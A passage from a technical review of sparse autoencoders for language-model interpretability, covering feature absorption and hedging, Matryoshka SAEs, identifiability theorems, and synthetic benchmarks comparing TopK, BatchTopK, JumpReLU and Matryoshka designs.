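| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Relation between features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect on the parent latent | Its encoder excludes the child, but its direction stays correct | Its encoder and direction both include part of the child |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Worse | Better |

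The last two rows suggest a way to detect hedging in a language model. If existing latents contain parts of missing features, they should lose those parts when new latents become available. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso continued training SAEs both with and without 64 added latents. They then measured how much of the difference between the two runs in the original latents' decoder directions lay along the new latents' decoder directions, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

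On Gemma 2 2B, this hedging degree was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to links to CSS, the files that style web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used in such links. Hedging predicts this kind of overlap, though the measure can't show that every change removed an error.

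No SAE width avoids both problems. A narrow SAE has too few latents, so it mixes features. Widening it adds more specific latents, which can take over from general ones and leave gaps in the general features.

### Behaviour spread over many directions

So far, each feature has had a single direction. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, consider behaviour that varies along many directions but comes with a simple cue, as written reasoning often comes with the word "wait". They model an activation as

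$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}.$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the cue's direction and $a$ is its amount. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ is random Gaussian variation, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. All $k$ directions are at right angles to each other, and the dictionary contains all of them.

Their lemma is the shrinkage formula applied to the cue, whose amount in the best L1 code is $\max(a-\lambda/2,\ 0)$. The same subtraction applies to every other direction, but there the typical amount is only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. The main theorem bounds the average squared length that the code keeps from these directions:

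$$\text{kept} \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, with the behaviour spread over 100 directions. The cue keeps an amount of 0.75. The other amounts are typically about 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.25, so the code keeps at most 1.4% of the behaviour's squared length. With 10 directions, it would keep about 24%. Representing all 100 amounts exactly would add a penalty of about 4 to the loss, while omitting them adds an error of about 1.

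TopK has a similar bias. With 10 active latents and 1,000 directions, it keeps at most 17% of the behaviour on average, but it keeps the cue whenever the cue is among the 10 largest amounts.

The theorem holds even for a good dictionary, but it assumes that the behaviour has no sparse structure. It would not apply if reasoning consisted of a few strong features at a time. Ma and colleagues describe the model as simplified and use it to motivate their experiments.

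Those experiments examined latents that fire more on reasoning than on ordinary web text, which earlier studies had treated as candidate reasoning features. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 latents with the largest difference in activation between the two kinds of text. They inserted a few of the tokens that activate each latent most strongly into ordinary text, and between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active, including those with small effects.

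They then tested 248 latents that had not responded to the inserted tokens. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote ordinary text meant to activate each latent and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to activate it. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". Amplifying three of the original candidates never improved accuracy on two sets of hard questions and sometimes reduced it sharply.

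This is good evidence against reading such latents as reasoning features, but weaker evidence that the loss causes the problem. The experiments did not vary the sparsity penalty, and selecting latents by how well they separate two kinds of text would favour verbal cues under any training objective. Reasoning could also be spread over many latents, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

### Matryoshka SAEs

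One of several remedies for absorption is to make the encoder use the same weights as the decoder. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that this eliminates absorption in toy models. Absorption needs a parent latent with encoder weights (1, −1) and decoder weights (1, 0), which is impossible when the weights are shared. Hedging can still occur, because it changes both sets of weights in the same way.

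Till proposed penalising similar decoder directions instead. A reader who tried this on a one-layer model reported that the reconstruction score fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, at nearly the same L0. That doesn't show that the latents are correct.

The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, changes the reconstruction error itself. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first $m$ of them to reconstruct the activation on their own, for several values of $m$:

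$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 .$$

Here, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The main experiments used $m$ = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and controlled sparsity with BatchTopK. Early latents affect every reconstruction term in the loss, so they need to be widely useful, while later ones can specialise.

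In the two-feature example, let the inner level contain only the first latent. With the true dictionary, that level fails to reconstruct the child on 5% of tokens, so its average error is 0.05. With the merged dictionary, the first latent is inactive on those tokens and the inner level misses both features, so the error is 0.10. Even with an L1 penalty at both levels, the true dictionary now has the lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is below about 0.63.

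Bussmann and colleagues compared ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including the name "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general latent for female words that still fired on "Lily".

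On Gemma 2 2B, they compared SAEs with 65,536 latents at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Removing a concept's latents also affected that concept more selectively in the Matryoshka SAEs. A language model's descriptions of the latents predicted where they would fire about as well for both types of SAE. Training took about 50% longer with five levels. Matryoshka SAEs have slightly higher reconstruction error at a given L0, which is the usual standard for comparing SAEs, but their latents did better on most of the other tests.

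Another drawback of the nested loss is that it encourages hedging, because its inner levels are narrow SAEs. In the two-feature example, tilting the inner level's only latent towards the child reduces that level's error from 0.05 to 0.038. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each level its own weight. Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it, so at the right weight the two errors can cancel. In a toy dataset with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost perfect latents.

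On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, but higher weights did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts. No single weight balanced every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise regards Matryoshka SAEs as strong candidates for large dictionaries that still leave some of the problems unsolved.

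### Is an absorbed latent a mistake?

The merged dictionary loses no information. In the two-feature example, the parent is present exactly when either latent fires, and the child is present when the second latent fires. *looking for feature absorption automatically* therefore describes absorption as a reparametrization of the features. Since "short" always starts with S, one latent for the whole word, including its spelling, might be more efficient than two latents that must fire together. One commenter on *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* similarly defends splitting, arguing that researchers can still trace circuits if an SAE cuts some features into smaller pieces.

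This defence works best for the specific latent. The general latent is harder to defend, because a person who labels it "starts with S" will be wrong about "short". Such gaps could matter a lot for a latent meant to detect deception. The gaps also depend on the SAE. In the children's-story model, changing only the SAE's number of latents changed whether "Lily" activated the latent for female words.

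What counts as efficient also depends on $\lambda$, as Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, show for a related choice between general and specific latents. Suppose that $k$ members of a family, such as apple, banana and pear, are present together. Each consists of a shared direction plus its own direction of length $\alpha$. Separate latents reconstruct them perfectly for an L0 penalty of $\lambda k$. One shared latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

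$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With three fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the switch comes at $\lambda = 0.375$. Nothing about the fruits changes at that value, so we can't tell which units the network uses just from which description has the lower loss.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for this pattern in SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, a small open model. The balance between shared and specific directions followed the predicted order across new word families, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. But adding a shared direction to the model's activations raised the general category's score by the same median amount as adding a specific one, so the intervention did not show which kind of direction the model uses as a unit.

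For first letters, the evidence favours calling absorption an error. The "short" latent affected the answer through the same direction that the model uses for other words starting with S. This suggests that the model has one variable for the letter and the SAE has split it. But these results come from spelling prompts. In ordinary text, the model may make little use of the first letter of "short", and a single latent for the word could then be the better description.

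## When does minimising the loss recover the features that produced the data?

Absorption depends on some combinations of features never occurring in the data. The merged latent for "short" worked because "short" never occurs without the feature for words that start with S. If it did, the true dictionary would need only one latent to represent "short" alone, while the merged dictionary would need both of its latents, one with a negative coefficient. More varied data can therefore rule out wrong dictionaries. A dictionary is identifiable when the data and the objective allow only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the latents.

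### When only one dictionary fits

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, studied data built from a dictionary of $m$ directions, with at most $k$ of them active in each sample. Suppose that another dictionary of the same size also reconstructs every sample perfectly from at most $k$ directions. Hillar and Sommer proved that it must be the original dictionary, up to order and scale, under two conditions:

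- Two different codes with at most $k$ active entries never produce the same activation. Recovering codes from a known dictionary requires this too.
- The data cover every possible combination of $k$ directions, with several samples of each. If the amounts are random, $k+1$ samples per combination are enough.

The proof is short when $k=1$. Every sample is a multiple of one true direction and of one direction in the competing dictionary. Two true directions can't correspond to the same competing direction, because they would then be multiples of each other, which the first condition forbids. The two dictionaries therefore match one to one. For larger $k$, samples that use the same $k$ directions fill a $k$-dimensional subspace, and the competing dictionary must have $k$ directions that span the same subspace. Intersecting these subspaces eventually isolates each direction.

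With 1,000 features and 10 active at a time, meeting the coverage condition takes about $2.9\times10^{24}$ samples, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations. The theorem doesn't show that recovery requires this many samples, and Hillar and Sommer cite experiments in which fewer were enough. But if some features never occur together, no amount of text would contain every combination.

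*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extended this kind of result to noisy data. The original theorem also assumes the researcher has chosen the right $m$ and $k$. It describes perfect solutions but doesn't show that any training method finds them.

### A theory of atomic features

Nobody knows the right $m$ for a language model, and SAEs probably have far fewer latents than the model has features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask what such undersized dictionaries find. They begin with a postulate, that a model represents every input $x$ as

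$$f(x) = \mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{z}(x),$$

where $\mathbf{A}$ contains $M$ directions of length 1, and $\mathbf{z}(x)$ gives the amount of each. The amounts are never negative, and at most $K$ are above zero on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that $\|\mathbf{A}\mathbf{v}\|_2 \ge \gamma\|\mathbf{v}\|_2$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every $\mathbf{v}$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. This is the lower half of the restricted isometry property described earlier. Peng and colleagues call the $M$ features atoms.

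Their first theorem requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together, in amounts that vary too freely to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. The coloured shapes described earlier don't meet this condition because "red" and "triangle" always had an amount of 1. Every red triangle therefore lay on a single line, and one latent could represent them all. If the two amounts varied independently, red triangles would fill part of a plane and one latent would not be enough.

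With rich data, consider any other dictionary that describes every input exactly and has similarly distinct directions. The theorem has three consequences:

- It can't use fewer than $K$ directions per input, however large it is.
- If it has fewer than $M$ directions, it needs at least $2K$ of them on some inputs.
- If it has exactly $M$ directions and uses at most $K$ per input, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order.

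Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word each day, but describing a tree without a sidewalk now takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

The hardest part of the proof is showing that a smaller dictionary needs twice as many directions per input. Richness guarantees that, for any $K$ atoms, the competing dictionary has a single set of directions that can rebuild all their mixtures. Peng and colleagues link each atom to the competing directions that rebuild it. If the competing dictionary always uses fewer than $2K$ directions at once, any $K$ atoms are linked to at most $2K-1$ directions in total. Any group of up to $2K$ atoms is also linked to at least as many directions as it has members, because otherwise the atoms would not be independent. They prove that these two facts let every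 atom be paired with its own direction, so the competing dictionary must have at least $M$ directions. They also verified their theoretical results with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

### What an undersized dictionary recovers

The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries with too few directions and imperfect reconstruction. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. The tail mass is the total for all atoms beyond the first $m$:

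$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j .$$

A dictionary with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

The constant $C$ depends on how accurate the recovery must be and on properties of the data, but not on $m$ or $M$. An atom is recovered when some latent has nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. As the dictionary grows, the tail mass shrinks, so the guarantee extends to rarer atoms.

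This is because a dictionary of the $m$ most common atoms would have an error of at most about $K$ times the tail mass, so a dictionary with close to the lowest possible error can't do much worse. Misrepresenting an atom that is common compared with the tail would make the error too large. This fits the earlier example of hedging, in which the only latent tilted towards the rarer child but stayed close to the parent's direction. That example is outside the theorem's conditions, however, because they exclude parents and children.

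The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the $i$-th atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, 10,000 latents are guaranteed to recover only about 100 atoms, even if $C$ is as small as 1. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

The theorem also makes favourable assumptions about the data and the objective. It assumes that exactly $K$ atoms are active on each input, that their amounts vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, and that whenever one atom is active, any other is absent at least a fixed share of the time. The objective is reconstruction error with a limit of $K$ active latents, so the theorem doesn't cover an L1 penalty. It also considers only dictionaries with sufficiently distinct directions, which ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce.

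### Parents and children

Hierarchies break one of these conditions, because a child is never active without its parent. Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for families of one parent and two children. They assume that exactly one child is active whenever the parent is, and that each child is active in a reasonable share of those cases. A dictionary with $m$ latents recovers all three members of a family if the parent's frequency is at least $C$ times the tail mass beyond the $m/3$ most common families.

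Here, recovery means only that the latents fire on the right inputs. Their directions can still differ from the true ones, because for a parent with amount $z_p$ and direction $\mathbf{a}_p$, and a child with amount $z_c$ and direction $\mathbf{a}_c$,

$$z_p\,\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\,\mathbf{a}_c = (z_p + \mu z_c)\,\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\,(\mathbf{a}_c - \mu\,\mathbf{a}_p).$$

If $\mu$ is zero or positive, both latents fire on the same inputs as before. The earlier example of absorption is the case $\mu = -1$, where the two equal amounts cancel in the parent latent. Peng and colleagues rule this out by allowing the child's amount to exceed the parent's, which would make the parent latent's amount negative on some inputs. Their limit of $K$ active latents is also high enough for parent and child to fire together. Whether absorption is the best solution therefore depends on how closely the two amounts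 are related, and on whether the sparsity limit or penalty favours merging them.

### Tests on embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one, that SAEs trained on different data will share latents, and that large enough SAEs will have latents for both parent and child features.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents using about 90 million texts, raising $k$ from 32 for the smaller SAEs to 128 for the two largest. They paired latents from different SAEs one to one and counted a pair as a match if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is generous, since it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, but random directions in thousands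 of dimensions are almost never that close.

In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in each of the five larger SAEs. For comparison, retraining the same Gemini SAE from another random start reproduced 87% of its directions. Common latents were generally more likely to persist than rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts. But persistence was much lower for SAEs with 32,768 latents, at 48.5% for Gemini and 38.9% for Nemotron.

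For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one from datasets built on Wikipedia and one from other datasets. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, matched in at most 15% of cases and usually in about 1%.

The researchers tested the third using labels with a known hierarchy: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each label, they found the single latent that best predicted it. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two largest SAEs.

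Some parent features disappeared at medium sizes and came back at larger ones. The table gives the share of words that activated the best latent for "starts with a" in three of the Gemini SAEs.

| Latents in the SAE | $k$ | Words in "ah-" | Words in "ab-" | Words in "ap-" | Words in "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

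Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog". An SAE with only one latent for the family uses a mixture of all three, which fires on every pet. With two latents, it uses "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can give each atom its own latent. Moving from two latents to three requires the amounts of "pet" and "cat" to vary separately, since otherwise the two merged latents would already reconstruct everything.

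However, the dip disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same $k$ as the largest. The medium-sized SAEs had probably lost the parent because $k$, the limit on active latents, was too low, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. This result supports raising $k$ with the number of latents, but it is not good evidence that adding latents alone brings parents back.

These tests don't establish the postulate. An embedding summarises a whole text, whereas most SAEs process a language model's activations one token at a time. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next. Persistence is also indirect evidence, because the same loss could favour the same wrong direction each time. If every SAE in a series merged "short" with "starts with S", the merged latent would persist too. The comparison with principal components makes it unlikely that similar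 data alone explain the matches, but it can't distinguish atoms from stable side effects of sparsity. In the simulations, setting $k$ far below its true value reduced the persistence of firing patterns more than that of directions, so a stable direction doesn't guarantee a stable firing pattern.

### The same data, different autoencoders

The theorems so far describe dictionaries with perfect or nearly optimal reconstruction. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask whether two SAEs trained independently on the same data end up with nearly the same dictionary and codes. Researchers can check this without knowing the true features. Agreement doesn't prove that the latents are right, but if the two SAEs disagree, at least one of them hasn't found the true features.

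Two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still activate different latents on the same input. Suppose both have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and each can use two latents at a time. One SAE can reconstruct the activation (1.4, 1.4) perfectly from the first two directions, and the other can do so from the last two. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

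They also prove a positive result that doesn't require every combination of features to occur. Two SAEs with low error must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, with differences that shrink to zero as the error does, if three conditions hold. First, the directions of the latents active on two randomly chosen inputs must together roughly preserve the length of any code. Second, the latents' activations must vary enough. Third, each latent must sometimes be the only one that two inputs share. A child feature can't meet the third condition, because two inputs that share the child also share its parent, so the theorem doesn't cover the hierarchies that lead to absorption.

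Nelson and colleagues then made three successive changes to the TopK SAE. They allowed negative amounts, added a penalty on directions that fail to preserve length, and gave the encoder five steps instead of one. They tested each version on synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and on activations from Pythia-160m. In the table, similarity is the average cosine between matched directions in two training runs, and overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

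| Version | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: similarity | Pythia: error | Pythia: similarity | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative amounts | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With length penalty as well | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the version with the lowest error was also almost perfectly stable. Part of its improvement over TopK is unsurprising, because the true amounts were often negative and an ordinary TopK SAE can't represent negative amounts. But on Pythia and the image model DINOv2, the version with the lowest error was the least stable of the four.

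Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation, but real activations may also fail to meet the theorem's conditions. The lowest error on Pythia was still about 15% of the activations' squared length, far from the limit in which the theorem determines the dictionary. Either way, choosing the SAE with the lowest error would have selected the one whose latents were most likely to change on retraining.

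### Spurious minima and anchoring

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse the reconstruction error when features are so sparse that they almost always occur alone, and show that it can be zero even though no latent matches a feature. For example, the features might be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three latents might have directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the encoder weights equal these directions and there are no biases, the SAE reconstructs each feature perfectly from two latents, neither of which points along a feature. An L1 penalty would favour the true directions here, because it would be 1 for them and 1.41 for these latents, but the theory covers only the reconstruction error.

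Training can also stall at a solution that isn't optimal. Suppose an SAE has two latents for these two features but can use only one at a time. The first latent fires on both features and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while the second never fires. The total error is 1, although a perfect solution exists. Changing the decoder alone can't reduce the error, because (0.5, 0.5) is the best single reconstruction for both features, and small changes to the encoder alone don't help either. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum. They prove that if an encoder can divide the features among latents in a way that gives some latent more than one feature, a spurious partial minimum exists for that division.

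At a partial minimum, changing the encoder and decoder together might still lower the error, so training won't necessarily get stuck there. Tang and colleagues don't prove that training ends up at one, but they report that restarting dead latents lowered the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, as we would expect if some latents had been stuck.

As a remedy, Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, in which the researcher picks some known feature directions and adds a term to the loss that pulls a few latents towards them. They tested it by training SAEs with 16,000 latents on data generated from 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder weights had a similarity above 0.95 with it, and excluded the anchored features from the count.

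| SAE | Recovered without anchoring | Recovered with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% |

Anchoring helped a little, but the choice of SAE mattered far more. The zeros are hard to interpret because the test compares encoder weights, which can differ from a feature's direction even when the decoder weights match it. Anchoring also requires the researcher to know some true features in advance. For image embeddings, Tang and colleagues instead used the average embedding of each labelled class, which again raises the question of whether human categories are the model's features.

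### Neither recovery nor merging

The two-feature example of absorption suggests that an SAE will either recover a parent and child or merge them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) looked for the boundary between these outcomes in a larger problem, with 256 features in 64 dimensions. In some settings, a fraction of the features were children that occurred only with their parents. Without such children, about eight features were active at a time. Plascencia trained standard ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and 256 or 512 latents, using 20 random starts for each of ten settings.

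None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the features, which required a separate latent for each feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.95. No latent merged two features, and only 0.42% of the features across all runs had a match. Yet the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, with codes 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. In the setting without nested pairs, about 123 of the 256 latents were active on an average input, instead of eight. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase.

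More training didn't help. In the setting with the best alignment, doubling the number of updates raised the median similarity between a feature and its closest latent only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then trained another 3,300 SAEs across all 165 settings of the original plan, using small random batches as most SAE researchers do. Again, none recovered the dictionary or merged a pair. A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents, so they couldn't have recovered 256 features.

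Plascencia points out that these results don't show that training missed the minimum of the loss. The proof that merging is optimal covers two features and assumes the best possible code for every input. These SAEs had many more features and had to compute their codes with a one-step encoder, so the minimum of their loss may be quite different.

A rough calculation for the setting without nested pairs suggests that the diffuse solution could have a lower loss than the true dictionary. The true codes have an average L1 norm of 8 × 1.5 = 12. An SAE could instead place two opposite latents on each of 64 perpendicular axes. One latent of each pair would always be active, the reconstruction would be perfect, and the L1 norm would average about 27. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty is only about 0.15 lower for the true codes. But if the encoder estimates each true feature with a dot product, interference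 from the other active features changes each amount by about 0.5. Over eight features, this adds roughly 1 to the loss, which in this experiment counts half the squared error. A trained encoder could do better than plain dot products, but it would have to remove most of this interference for the true dictionary to have the lower loss. If it can't, longer training won't recover the features, and researchers would need to change the encoder or the objective.

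## How do sparse autoencoders score when the true features are known?

Plascencia's SAEs found almost none of the features in their synthetic data, whereas Tang and colleagues' TopK SAEs found about 85% of theirs. These scores depend on the SAE, but also on how researchers generate the data and what they count as finding a feature.

### Building and scoring a synthetic test

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give a general recipe. They assign every feature a random direction of length 1 and then generate each activation in three steps:

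1. Draw a number from a normal distribution for each feature, and turn the feature on if the number is above a threshold. A threshold of 1.28 turns a feature on 10% of the time. If the numbers for two such features have a correlation of 0.5, both features are on in about 3.2% of activations, compared with 1% if they were independent.
2. Turn off any child feature whose parent is off. If the children exclude one another, as breeds of dog do, keep only one.
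3. Draw an amount for each remaining feature, multiply the feature's direction by it, and add up the results.

A realistic test needs more features than dimensions, so that directions overlap. It also needs a few common features and many rare ones. Some features should be correlated or arranged in hierarchies, because these relationships lead to hedging and absorption. The SAE should also have fewer latents than there are features, as researchers expect is the case for SAEs trained on language models.

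The simplest score counts a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity to the closest latent is high enough. One latent can then count for several features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents this by matching latents to features one to one, choosing the matching that maximizes total similarity, and averaging the similarity across pairs. Feature hierarchies complicate both scores, because a good latent for "poodle" may also contain some of the direction for its parent feature, "dog". Peng and colleagues therefore removed the parent's direction from both the child feature and the latent before comparing them.

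A latent can point in the right direction and still fire at the wrong times, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also treat each latent as a detector for its closest feature and compute its F1 score.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the number of true features and the number active at a time. The features fired independently and had no hierarchy.

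When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, although all three kinds explained about 67% of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a second setting, the most common features fired on about 6% of activations and the rarest on about one in 316,000. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, as we would expect from Peng and colleagues' recovery principle.

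These percentages count every feature equally, however rare it is. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 43% of features account for about 99% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 8% account for about 55%. TopK therefore mostly missed features that hardly ever appear, while the other three SAEs missed close to half of the features in a typical activation.

Although Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test, with correlated features, would only be harder, their own test is unusually hard in one respect, because its feature directions are so crowded. Suppose an encoder used plain dot products with the true directions. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, interference would give about 40 inactive features a dot product above 1, the typical value for an active feature. The same calculation for 73,728 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, with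 160 active, gives about five. This assumes random directions, but it suggests that packing 32 features into each dimension makes far more inactive features look active in a small space than in a large one.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard test, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees with three levels below the root, where each parent has four mutually exclusive children. Firing probabilities range from 0.05% to 40%. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, and train on 200 million activations.

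Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, with the highest MCC and an F1 score that peaked at about 0.88, but their reconstruction was poor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained linear probes with the correct labels, which reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these features much more accurately than any of the SAEs did.

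Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the remaining errors to the design and training of SAEs, because the features in this test are directions that add together. The objective could also be a cause, since hedging lowers the loss when an SAE has too few latents.

Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the clearest conflict between the loss and the features. These SAEs choose $k$ latents one at a time, each time finding the latent that best matches what remains of the activation and subtracting that latent's contribution. They explained the most variance of the five kinds tested but had poor MCC and F1 scores. If we ranked the SAEs by reconstruction error at a fixed L0, we would choose Matching Pursuit over Matryoshka, which had much better latents.

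To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. Matching Pursuit SAEs then explained more of the variance, even though their MCC and F1 scores fell, while the other SAEs explained less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce reconstruction error without learning the features.

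They suggest that this is why the simple encoder of ordinary SAEs is so hard to beat, since a more powerful encoder has more ways to overfit. But that may not be true of every stronger encoder. Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder gave both the lowest error and the most stable latents on synthetic data that lacked the hierarchies and correlations of SynthSAEBench.

### TopK and BatchTopK

The gap between 99.9% and 3 features out of 3,200 is surprising because TopK and BatchTopK differ only in whether the limit on active latents applies to each activation or to a whole batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter per-activation limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions, but they did not test this.

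The gap doesn't appear in every synthetic test. TopK and BatchTopK did almost equally well on Tang and colleagues' data, where the directions were much less crowded. But Korznikov and colleagues found a gap again when they trained their four kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench. In the table, similarity is the mean cosine between features and their closest latents.

| SAE | Variance explained, $k=20$ | Similarity, $k=20$ | Variance explained, $k=100$ | Similarity, $k=100$ |
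|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports MCC values between 0.56 and 0.79 for 35 SAEs trained on the same synthetic data, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. These results are hard to reconcile with those in the benchmark paper, which found Matryoshka SAEs to be the best of its five kinds. The two studies' similarity scores aren't identical, but that alone is unlikely to make the best method in one study the worst in the other.

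Training settings probably explain some of the difference. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own experiment, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted theirs to the benchmark. They found that raising the initial threshold of JumpReLU SAEs from 0.1 to 0.5, along with the initial length of the latents' directions, removed most of about 200 dead latents. They also gave each level of the Matryoshka SAE its own extra loss for reviving dead latents, which improved recovery, especially at low L0. Neither of their studies included TopK, so we don't know whether better settings would eliminate its lead over BatchTopK. The very low scores for BatchTopK and Matryoshka are therefore weak evidence against those designs, but they are still good evidence that an SAE can explain most of the variance without finding the features, because that happened whatever the cause.

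### Matching latents that never fire

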